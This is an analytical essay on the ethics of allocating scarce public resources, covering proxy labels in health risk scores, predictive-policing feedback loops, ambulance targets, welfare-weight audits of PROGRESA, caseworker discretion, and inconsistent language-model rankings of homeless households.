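Scarcity can also change which rule people think is right. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but many emergency plans switch to saving as many lives as possible, as New York's 2015 guidelines on ventilators in a flu pandemic did. Echenique and colleagues looked for a single rule that would make this switch depend on how well off the whole group is.

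A simple threshold for switching between maximising the average and maximin doesn't work. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival. It can raise a frail patient's chance from 10% to 20%, or a stronger patient's from 50% to 100%. The hospital maximises average survival in an emergency, defined as welfare below 40%, and otherwise uses maximin, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible. If it maximises the average and treats the stronger patient, it measures welfare by the average, which is 55%, so there is no emergency and it should have used maximin. If it uses maximin and treats the frail patient, it measures welfare by the lowest chance, which is 20%, so there is an emergency and it should have maximised the average.

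Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the rule change gradually. In their simplest version, the welfare level v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average chance + v × lowest chance

The level v appears on both sides of the equation, so the more welfare an allocation produces, the more weight the worst-off patient gets. Solving for v gives the average divided by (1 + average − lowest). Now suppose there are 60 ventilators for 100 patients with the same odds as before.

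| Frail patients | Order of treatment | Expected survivors | Lowest chance | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Frail first | 72 | 20% | 0.474 |
| 10 | Strong first | 76 | 10% | 0.458 |
| 30 | Frail first | 56 | 20% | 0.412 |
| 30 | Strong first | 68 | 10% | 0.430 |

If ten patients are frail, treating them first means four fewer expected survivors, and the rule still gives them priority. With thirty frail patients, the loss rises to twelve expected survivors, and the rule gives priority to the stronger patients instead. The switch comes at twenty frail patients, or at a lower number if there are fewer ventilators.

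If 61 patients were frail, at least one would be left at 10% whatever the hospital did. Judged by the lowest chance alone, treating the other 60 frail patients first would therefore not count as helping the worst off. Few doctors would accept that reasoning. A prioritarian formula would avoid it by giving extra weight to each frail patient's gain.

The conflict also depends on the assumption that a ventilator doubles everybody's chance of survival. If it added ten percentage points for everybody, both orders would save the same number of people, so the hospital would have no reason to put the stronger patients first. Doctors can investigate which assumption is closer to the truth.

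Governments sometimes do the opposite and give the worst off more priority during a crisis. When Indonesia's economy shrank by more than 13% in the Asian financial crisis, its government gave scholarships to the poorest students. In 2021, American pandemic aid legislation barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. Echenique and colleagues show that this pattern fits a reversed version of their rule, which gives the worst off more priority as welfare falls. They suggest that people might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, but not prefer the equal incomes if every amount were doubled.

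The mathematics can describe both patterns, so a government can't use it to decide which to follow. Part of the difference may be factual, because a scholarship can keep a poor child in school, while a ventilator may do little for a dying patient. If so, a prioritarian could support both policies under the same rule.

### What a trial could change

Suppose a trial showed that the poorest of the three households would gain 9 from a grant, not 2. Need-based and effect-based targeting would then both give that household a grant. The remaining choice would be between raising the household at 35 by 8 and raising the household at 50 by 10. To favour the household at 35, a council would have to give its gains only slightly more than 1.25 times the weight. If the trial instead found that a grant did nothing for the poorest household, utilitarians and prioritarians would both give the money to someone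 else, and anyone who still wanted the poorest household to get it would have to explain why.

Sharma and Wilder assume that help is meant to improve people's outcomes, and they acknowledge that policymakers who reject this assumption may do better to target vulnerability directly. Some people think a society owes help to those in the greatest need even if others would gain more from it. A trial can measure how much welfare is lost by following that principle, but not whether the loss is too great.

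Researchers can also study which principle people hold. According to Sharma and Wilder, *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das, Fowler and Vorobeychik, 2022) did this for homelessness services, investigating whether decision-makers would rather give limited housing assistance to more vulnerable households or to those that would make the best use of more intensive help. An agency can learn from such research how many people favour each principle, but the minority could still be right.

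## Does a better proxy remove the problem?

Whether a council favours the neediest people or those who would gain most, it has to measure need or benefit, and it usually has to use a proxy. Some researchers treat a bad proxy as a measurement error, which an agency can fix by predicting something closer to what it cares about. Others think every replacement carries a value judgement, so a better proxy changes the judgement without removing it. Evidence on three proxies helps to decide between these views: health spending for health need, arrests for crime, and response times for lives saved.

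### Spending as a measure of sickness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. The industry estimates that such tools cover roughly 200 million Americans a year.

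The tool turned a year of insurance claims into a risk score for the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses and medicines, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th.

Outside researchers can seldom examine commercial software, but here they had the inputs, the scores, and the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally sick. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

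The gap arose because the tool predicted spending. Its predictions were accurate, about equally so for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending would underestimate how sick Black patients were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

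To measure the effect of this gap, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, so the 46.5% measures the size of the gap and is not a forecast of what a new tool would achieve.

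### Three labels for the same patients

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

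| Label | Top group's share of all costs | Its share of avoidable costs | Its share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The original tool's maker then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The change required no new statistical technique, and the researchers conclude that "label biases are fixable".

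That is strong evidence for the measurement view. But each label in the table does best in its own column. A hospital that mainly wants to predict its bills has a reason to keep total cost, one that wants to prevent emergencies has a reason to prefer avoidable cost, and one that wants to find the sickest patients should predict chronic conditions. The hospital can see from the table what it gives up with each label, but it still has to decide which loss to accept. The company's combined label also needed a rate of exchange between illness and dollars, which medical records don't contain.

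The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. It counts mild asthma and heart failure as one condition each. It also depends on diagnosis, so someone who never sees a doctor may appear healthy. And it measures need, but the sickest patients may not be the ones a nurse can help most.

These remaining judgements are less troubling than the one the new label removed. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh asthma against heart failure, but hardly anyone would defend giving a nurse to a healthier patient because a sicker one couldn't get time off work to see a doctor and so had lower medical bills.

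*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have approved spending as a reliable measure of how much care people use, and that the real objection to using it as a measure of need is ethical. But whether spending passes depends on the test. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem empirically, by comparing the scores with blood tests and diagnoses. They made their value judgement earlier, when they decided that a programme for people with complex health needs should be tested against health.

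### Health tools since 2019

The 2019 study describes a tool from the past decade, and its data are even older. Since then, researchers have developed ways to find a bad label with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) describes a method that compares how easily software can learn about different groups. With 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, the method could identify the least biased of the three labels above.

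An agency can sometimes reduce the bias by giving the model less information, without finding a new label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that extra information can make a model worse at predicting the outcome people care about. Suppose two men are equally likely to commit a crime, but one lives on a heavily patrolled street, where the police are more likely to catch him. Including their addresses will make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

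Practice has changed less than the methods have. According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026), researchers still often use spending or the number of visits as a proxy for health. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* (2024) presents a model that predicts costs as well as hospital and emergency visits for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Its developers checked for racial bias, partly by comparing predicted with actual costs in each group. The tool in the 2019 study would have passed that check, since its cost forecasts were about right for both groups.

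Outsiders cannot easily find out how many commercial tools have stopped using spending as a label, because vendors usually keep their methods private. When Scientific American reported the original findings in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), eight of the top American health insurers declined to comment. Obermeyer told the magazine that spending is tempting because it summarises many health needs in one number and is already in many datasets.

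### Arrests as a measure of crime

PredPol, the crime-prediction tool, used a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raised the forecast for the same area, and the effect faded over time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's explanation that this works better for earthquakes than for crime because police officers, unlike seismographs, are not everywhere.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. They made the estimates by combining a 2011 national survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

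They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police attention at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a second simulation, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for other areas kept growing.

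Lum answers the main objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. One objection is that people may not use drugs where they live. She replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, that most drug use happens indoors, and that the loop in the second simulation would occur wherever people used drugs. Her reply is fair, but the 20% figure was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how strong the loop is in a real city.

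Another objection is that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Lum replies that the argument applies to any crime that police record unevenly. The argument is therefore weaker for burglary, which victims often report.

PredPol's founders ran their own study in Los Angeles (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). According to a 2021 summary by The Markup, an American news outlet, people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. If so, the software didn't make arrests more unequal than the analysts did, but this doesn't show that the analysts' choices were fair.

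### How a small difference runs away

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically using a model with two districts and one officer. In the model, an urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour.

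Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the red district and 11% of visits to the black one. Each visit to the black district adds slightly more balls on average, and more black balls lead to more visits there. Ensign and colleagues prove that the black district's share of visits will approach 100%, although it has only 52% of the crime. If the two districts had exactly the same crime rate, the split would settle at a random level, with odds that depended on the balls in the urn at the start. Starting with one ball of each colour, every split from all red to all black would be equally likely.

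Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop, because residents report crimes no matter where the officer is. The table shows the results of the researchers' formula for two pairs of districts, first with discovered crimes only and then with discovered and reported crimes weighted equally.

| Crime rates in the two districts | Quieter district's share of crime | Its share of visits, discovered crimes only | Its share of visits, both kinds |
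|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 20% | 33.3% | 0% | 26.8% |

With both kinds of crime, the error almost disappears when the districts are similar, but it is substantial when one has twice as much crime as the other.

Ensign and colleagues also found a correction, which is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in one district and 100 in another, and finds a crime on 10% of the days in each. The records will contain 90 crimes from the first district and 10 from the second. If the police discard 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's, 9 remain from each, which correctly reflects the equal crime rates. When the researchers filtered the data this way in simulations of PredPol, its forecasts varied around the correct proportions.

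The correction works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers in the first district search people twice as aggressively, they'll record 180 crimes there, and the filter will leave 18 crimes in the first district and 9 in the second. The researchers also assume that residents report crime at its true rate, and acknowledge that their solutions might not work without such assumptions.

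*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems in Baltimore City* (2026) compared three systems in a more realistic simulation, using real crime data. Bias grew in most scenarios, but it could subside for a time when the pattern of recorded crime changed, so a runaway loop is a serious risk but not a certainty.

Better data can correct some of the error in crime forecasts. A police force could also leave out the crimes that officers discover themselves, as the Cambridge index does, but its forecasts would then miss most drug dealing. Choosing whether to count these crimes therefore involves deciding which crimes patrols should target.

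A police force with a perfect map of crime would still have to decide where to patrol. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 30% of the crime should get 30% of the police, and justify this by imagining a force with exactly enough officers to stop all crime. A real force might prefer to patrol where it can prevent the most crime, or to weight crimes by severity (though the sentencing-based weights discussed earlier have their own feedback risk). In Oakland, patrolling in proportion to drug use would spread officers across the whole city. However accurate the survey of drug use, some residents would call that fair, while others would want the police to concentrate on violent dealers and leave drug users to doctors.

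### Crime forecasting in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company closed at the end of 2023. Forecasting continues under other names, including in the knife-crime maps in England and the pilot in Sarasota. The R Street Institute describes the results of forecasting places as mixed, but considers its most disciplined form an extension of hot-spot policing, which has strong evidence behind it.

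Forecasting which people will offend is more controversial than forecasting where crime will happen. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover maps that rank places by predicted crime.

Predictive policing in the United States now draws on much more than crime records. In September 2026 Techdirt, a technology news site, relayed an investigation by 404 Media into "predictive policing units" at the Border Patrol. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass leads to local police, who stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. This creates a new version of the old measurement problem, because if officers search only the drivers the software flags, they will never learn what they would have found in other cars,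 and each successful search will seem to confirm the pattern.

Cameras reduce the dependence on patrols, since they record every car that passes. According to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on WIRED, the American company Flock Safety has built a system on a camera network that covers more than 6,000 communities. Police can use it to find out whose cars appeared most often in an area during a given period. But people who live or work near a crime scene will also appear often, so frequent presence is a poor proxy for involvement, even when the recording is complete.

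### Response times as a measure of lives saved

Emergency services often set a target such as reaching a given share of urgent calls within eight minutes. Under this target, a two-minute response counts the same as a seven-minute one, and a nine-minute response the same as a thirty-minute one. Many models for choosing ambulance stations use the same kind of cut-off. In *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (2008), Erhan Erkut, Armann Ingolfsson and Güneş Erdoğan replaced the cut-off with a survival function, which gives a patient's chance of survival for each response time, and chose stations to maximise the expected number of survivors. Using data from Edmonton, Canada, they found that this gave better plans than the cut-off did.

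In an invented case, a service expects 100 cardiac arrests and has two plans for placing its crews. A patient's chance of survival starts at 40% and falls by 3 percentage points for each minute of waiting until it reaches zero.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | 60 calls in 7.5 minutes, 40 in 15 | 50 calls in 4 minutes, 50 in 9 |
| Reached within eight minutes | 60 | 50 |
| Average response time | 10.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
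| Expected survivors | 10.5 | 20.5 |

An eight-minute target favours plan 1, which meets it for 60 of 100 patients, while plan 2 meets it for 50. But plan 2 saves about twice as many people. Under plan 1, the 60 patients reached in time each have a 17.5% chance of survival, and the other 40 have none. Under plan 2, half the patients have a 28% chance and the other half have a 13% chance. The target counts a four-minute response the same as an eight-minute one, and counts a nine-minute response as a complete failure.

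A stricter target doesn't solve this, because both plans would score zero with a three-minute cut-off. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes a system that supports a three-minute emergency target by recommending routes and letting neighbouring patrols cover for busy ones. During a demonstration, the map showed reports ranging from gas leaks and fights to vehicle thefts. Reaching a fight in four minutes instead of ten could prevent a serious injury, but neither response would count if the police counted only arrivals within three minutes. Somebody who wakes up to find their car gone loses little by waiting ten minutes. The Dubai system records how quickly patrols reach incidents, so the police could examine the full range of response times for each type of call.

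Targets can also distort the records that services use to measure success. England had an eight-minute ambulance target in the early 2000s. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) discusses records with a suspicious number of responses just inside the limit. If success were measured with the survival function above, changing a recorded response time from 8 minutes 5 seconds to 8 minutes would add only a quarter of a percentage point to the patient's chance of survival, so there would be little reason to cheat.

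The survival function is a better proxy for lives saved, but the service still has to decide whether to maximise lives saved. Suppose plan 3 would reach 80 calls in 4.5 minutes and the other 20, all from outlying villages, in 20 minutes. It would save 21.2 people on average, 0.7 more than plan 2, and do better on the eight-minute target. But nobody in the outlying villages would survive, whereas under plan 2 every patient has at least a 13% chance. Whether the extra lives saved justify taking that chance away from the villagers is a question about fairness, which the service could not answer just by knowing every response time exactly.

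The curve also applies only to cardiac arrest. Someone with a broken hip will probably survive a 40-minute wait, but in great pain. A service that measured only survival would give that patient no priority. To avoid this, it would need to decide how to weigh pain relief against saving lives, or set a maximum wait.

### What a perfect forecast would leave open

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five sources of "target variable bias", which are ways a label can mislead people who use it to make decisions. The examples and remedies in the table are illustrations.

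| Source | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error: the record differs from what people care about | Spending is low for a sick patient who can't reach a clinic | Examine a sample of patients |
| Intervention effects: past decisions changed the outcome | A nurse's visits kept a patient well, so similar patients look as if they need no help | Run a trial |
| Selective labels: the outcome is known only for some people | Police know the contents only of the cars they searched | Search a random sample of cars |
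| Selection bias: past decisions favoured some groups, so the data represent them unevenly | A bank has few repayment records for people to whom it rarely lent | Give those records more weight |
| Confounding: something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A caseworker acted on the fear in a caller's voice | Record it, or assign some help at random |

Better data can reduce all five, but collecting it places a burden on people. Random searches would show the police what they miss, but would also subject innocent drivers to searches for the sake of the data. A trial that withholds a nurse from some patients raises a similar problem. Even when an error is purely factual, someone has to decide how much of a burden is justified to correct it and who should bear that burden.

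Outcome measurement error is the hardest to check. A hospital can test a forecast of spending against actual spending, but no record contains each patient's true need. Guerdan and colleagues point out that software therefore can't learn the link between the proxy and the target from past data. Someone has to propose a link and defend it with several imperfect checks. One check is whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts others, as Obermeyer and colleagues tested with their three labels. Researchers seldom do this much checking. Of 72 experiments on how people use predictions to make decisions, 66 assumed that the proxy and the target were the same and that the data included everything relevant.

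Their framework treats the target as definite but unobserved. That suits disease, where doctors can often agree on a better test, but it suits "need" less well, because people may mean different things by the word and no measurement can be accurate for all of them.

The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, helps separate faults in the label from errors in prediction. In this test, people imagine software that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. With a perfect forecast of spending, the tool in the 2019 study would still have underestimated how sick Black patients were, so the fault lay in using spending as the label.

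The test becomes more useful if the oracle can predict everything anyone might want to measure. Suppose a hospital has one place left in its programme and knows exactly what would happen to three patients next year without it. The first would cost $60,000, nearly all of it for a planned operation. The second would cost $30,000, including $25,000 of emergency care that better support could avoid. The third would cost $15,000 but have six chronic illnesses flare up. The hospital would choose the first patient if it ranked them by total cost, the second by avoidable cost and the third by number of illnesses. If its managers disagree only because they have different guesses about what a nurse could prevent, a trial could settle the matter. If they would still disagree after seeing the results, they disagree about what the programme is for.

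## Is a written objective easier to hold to account than human discretion?

The hospital's managers can keep disagreeing about what their programme is for as long as a doctor picks the patient, but software can't rank the three patients until somebody chooses whether to rank them by total cost, avoidable cost or number of illnesses. Some scholars think having to choose makes public decisions easier to check. Others think it can break agreements that hold only because nobody has spelled them out.

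### The case for writing it down

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein set out the argument for explicit formulas in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They first point out that it is hard to prove an official has discriminated. A housing officer who turns somebody down may not know her own motives, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be her real ones. With an algorithm, an investigator can ask to see which outcome, inputs and past records its builders chose.

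An investigator can also experiment on a formula. If a council has 500 housing applications on file, she can change the postcode on every form, run the software again and count how many decisions change. If 40 do, postcode affects decisions, whether or not anyone intended it to. She can't repeat the test on a housing officer, who would remember the files and know that someone was watching.

A formula can also quantify trade-offs that officials make without stating them. Suppose the council has 20 homes. If it houses the 20 neediest applicants, 9 of them will probably still have a home in two years, compared with 14 if it houses the 20 with the best prospects. The council can then see that putting need first means five fewer people are expected to still have a home. An officer who houses some applicants from each group is also trading need against results, but neither she nor anyone else could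 say at what rate.

Holding a written objective to account depends on somebody keeping the records and letting outsiders use them, which Kleinberg and his co-authors want the law to require. Researchers needed that kind of access to find the racial gap in the health-spending tool. A secret formula may be harder to challenge than an officer whom people can identify and contact.

American homelessness services show what can happen when a formula is open to inspection. Many use the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that gives people points for things such as poor health and time without a home. Researchers have criticised it for racial bias and for predicting outcomes poorly. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes how Los Angeles once used the scores to rank people who scored between 8 and 17 for supportive housing. The city fixed this faulty ranking by adopting a revised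 questionnaire and no longer using scores to decide who comes first. The score now helps decide who is eligible, and somebody still has to choose among those people.

### The case for leaving it vague

Suppose half of a council wants to house families with children first and the other half wants to house people sleeping on the street first. Both vote to fund homes for "those in greatest need". Officers then decide case by case, each side sees some of the people it wanted to help housed, and the scheme survives.

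A points system requires an exchange rate between different kinds of need. If each child is worth 5 points and each month on the street is worth 1, a mother with two children ties with a man who has spent ten months on the street. The council may have to vote on those numbers, and the losing side may then vote against the whole scheme. Or the software supplier may set them, and the council then adopts weights it never discussed. Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller raise this kind of problem in *Explaining machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020). Machine learning needs explicit objectives, while public policy often relies on compromises between aims that nobody has ranked.

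Sunstein had earlier explained why such compromises can be valuable. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he pointed out that people can agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why, or agree on a broad principle while disagreeing about what it requires. This lets people with very different beliefs live under the same laws. Those who lose an argument lose one case, without the state rejecting their whole outlook. These agreements also leave room to change course as people learn more.

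This is a good argument against making a council adopt a single theory of need. It is a weaker argument against using numbers at all, because people can agree on a number for different reasons. One councillor might accept 5 points for a child because children suffer more in shelters, and another because housing them early saves money later. The commission that wrote America's federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s couldn't agree on the purpose of punishment, so it took past sentences as its starting point.

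Vague criteria also harm people who are hard to identify. If officers deciding case by case tend to favour applicants who write good letters, those who can't will lose year after year. Nobody voted for that preference, and it's difficult to show that an officer has broken a rule when none is written down.

### Working backwards from decisions

Even when nobody has written down an objective, decisions can reveal the weights it would have to give different people's welfare. Suppose a council gives its last grant to Ana, who would gain 4 points of welfare, and turns down Ben, who would gain 10. If the forecasts are right and the choice was deliberate, the council is treating a point for Ana as worth at least 2.5 times a point for Ben. If it had chosen Ben, we would learn only that it treats a point for Ana as worth at most 2.5 times a point for Ben. Each choice limits what the weights could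 be, and thousands of choices can narrow them down.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this idea into a method for auditing real programmes. They assume that the value a policy places on helping a household is

S = w × (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃ + a)

The g terms are the estimated effects on the household's consumption, its children's health and their schooling. Each b is the value the policy implies for that effect, and a is the implied value of giving help regardless of the effects. The welfare weight w depends on the kind of household. Software searches for the values of w, b and a that make the actual ranking most likely, allowing for some random error.

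A ranking alone can't separate w from b. If a policy puts large families first, it may favour large families (w), or it may value something they gain more of (b). The researchers therefore assume that some facts, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much the household benefits but not how much the policy favours it. If two households differ only in such facts and the one that would gain more ranks higher, that suggests the policy values the gain.

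The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican cash programme that scored households for poverty. Programme staff randomly chose 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait until 2000, which let the researchers estimate who benefited. The table uses their estimates to show how much an indigenous household's gains counted if a non-indigenous household's counted as 1.

| Basis | Weight on indigenous households |
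|---|---|
| 1999 ranking, as if everyone benefited equally | 1.83 |
| 1999 ranking, allowing for benefits | 0.84 |
| 2003 ranking, allowing for benefits | 1.06 |
| Mexican residents surveyed in 2023 | 1.07 |

Indigenous households gained so much more from the money than other households did that a programme indifferent to ethnicity would have ranked them higher than this one did in 1999. Someone who looked only at the ranking might instead accuse the programme of favouring them. Publishing the programme's written formula would not have been enough to reveal that it gave their welfare less weight. Officials had built the score with a statistical procedure that approximated which households had low incomes, and nobody had to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count.

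The programme's policy documents emphasised children's health and education as well as poverty. In the audit, however, the researchers estimated that less than 1% of the value implied by the ranking came from health and schooling, while about 55% came from simply handing over the money and 45% from higher consumption. This doesn't show that officials were insincere, because the programme had almost no average effect on days missed from school and the estimated weights on health and schooling are very imprecise.

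### How firm are the implied values?

The main analysis measures gains by the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% rise counts the same for everybody. On that measure, the estimate of 0.84, with a margin of error from 0.80 to 0.96, suggests that the programme slightly disfavoured indigenous households. When Björkegren and colleagues used pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households was above 1. The margin of error covers only statistical uncertainty, so it doesn't reflect this choice of measure.

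Suppose one household lives on 100 pesos and another on 200, and a grant would give each an extra 20. On a logarithmic scale, the poorer household gains almost twice as much, so ranking it first doesn't require giving it extra weight. In pesos, both gain the same amount, and the same ranking implies a preference for the poorer household. An auditor who wants to infer the value judgements behind a ranking therefore has to make one of her own first, about what counts as a gain.

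Other choices matter too. The weight was also above 1 when the researchers used only the list of who was eligible, without the full order. When they left consumption out of the benefits, the results were close to the ranking itself. A more flexible method of estimating who benefits made little difference.

The results also changed between versions of the study. In 2022, Björkegren and colleagues put the indigenous weight at 0.88, using a different method of estimating benefits and a slightly smaller sample. Their survey of residents then implied a weight of about 0.94, with a wide margin of error, so the public seemed to agree with the policy. The larger survey in 2023 gave 1.07, which suggests a mismatch between the public's view and the policy. In the earlier version, a planner who cared only about health would have favoured indigenous households, but in the published tables she would be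 almost indifferent between the groups.

Under most of these changes, a more modest conclusion still holds, that indigenous households ranked high largely because of how much they gained. It remains uncertain whether the programme slightly favoured or slightly disfavoured them. Either way, the implied values do not establish what officials intended, since officials may have been wrong about who would benefit or may have noticed signs of need that the survey missed.

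VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the researchers, points out that campaigners could run such an audit on, for example, a vaccine allocation plan without officials' permission, and take the results to a public hearing. The method also works on yes-or-no decisions, so in principle they could audit a caseworker as well as a formula. They would need records of the caseworker's decisions and good estimates of who benefits, ideally from a randomised trial, and few offices have both.

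### A default with a few exceptions

Many services let a caseworker overrule a formula's recommendation. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies a caseworker who may do this only a limited number of times. By default, the formula gives each place to the neediest household. She wants to override it when a less needy household would gain more, but each override leaves her with fewer for later cases.

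Suppose she has one override to use over two weeks. Each week there is an even chance that the neediest household is also the one that would gain most, so she has nothing to correct. Otherwise, an override adds either 2 or 10 points of welfare, with equal probability, for an average of 6. If she saves the override for the second week, she has a one-in-two chance of needing it, so its expected gain is 3 points. She should therefore use it in the first week for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2.

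If the possible gains were 5 and 7, the average would be the same, but she should use the override at the first opportunity, since both exceed 3. Multiplying every gain by a hundred would not change her decision. The researchers prove that, more generally, how often the best caseworker departs from the rule depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, she should be patient.

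The caseworker can therefore make the best decision available each time and still treat like cases differently, which is awkward for accountability. In the example with gains of 2 and 10, she turns away a household that would gain an extra 2 points in the first week but gives the place to an identical one in the second, because an override left unused after that is worthless.

The researchers looked for similar patterns in homelessness records from St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers assigned households to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which offers more support and is scarcer. The caseworkers followed no formula, so the researchers trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual decision, and treated departures from its predictions as discretion.

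Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions varied with the space available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. When about six more households than usual had left the shelters, those odds were 16% higher. The odds of a departure in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

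Using more transitional housing when more is available makes sense, and a household could probably accept that as a reason. The day of the week it arrived is harder to accept. But the Monday effect may have an innocent explanation, since people who wait over a weekend may arrive in worse condition. The researchers don't observe how much anyone gained, and they describe the results as consistent with their model, not as proof of it. The decision tree may also have missed facts that any caseworker would have noticed.

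A council could use such a limit deliberately by giving each caseworker, say, ten exceptions a year and recording the reason for each. An auditor could read ten explanations more easily than a thousand. The limit would itself be a value judgement, though, and a caseworker who had used all ten exceptions would have to follow the default even in an urgent case.

### Asking a language model

An office could also paste two households' details into a language model and ask which one should get housing. The office would then have neither a formula to publish nor an official who made the choice. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Street-Level AI*, using questionnaires that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people completed in St. Louis.

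The data were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers. The instructions mentioned need and scarce resources but gave no rule for weighing need against benefit. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs, and the researchers used a standard method to turn the answers into a ranking. They then repeated the process. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

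| Group | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Models against VI-SPDAT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

A family near the top of the list in one run could easily have been near the bottom in the next. Each run used a different sample of pairs, but households were in over a hundred comparisons each on average, so sampling probably explains little of the difference. The rankings' disagreement with the VI-SPDAT counts less against them, since the questionnaire has its own faults.

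The researchers also compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions. When one single adult had received intensive housing help and another had not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the recipient higher 69% of the time. Llama did so about 62% of the time and DeepSeek about 52%, barely better than chance. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance.

The researchers gave larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, a simpler test with ten pairs of households from published research. The models usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again, but they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. When the researchers showed the models only forecasts of who would become homeless again, nearly all consistently chose the household with better prospects, but GPT-3.5 almost always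 chose the more vulnerable one. An office that switched AI suppliers could therefore move from need-based to effect-based targeting without anyone deciding to.

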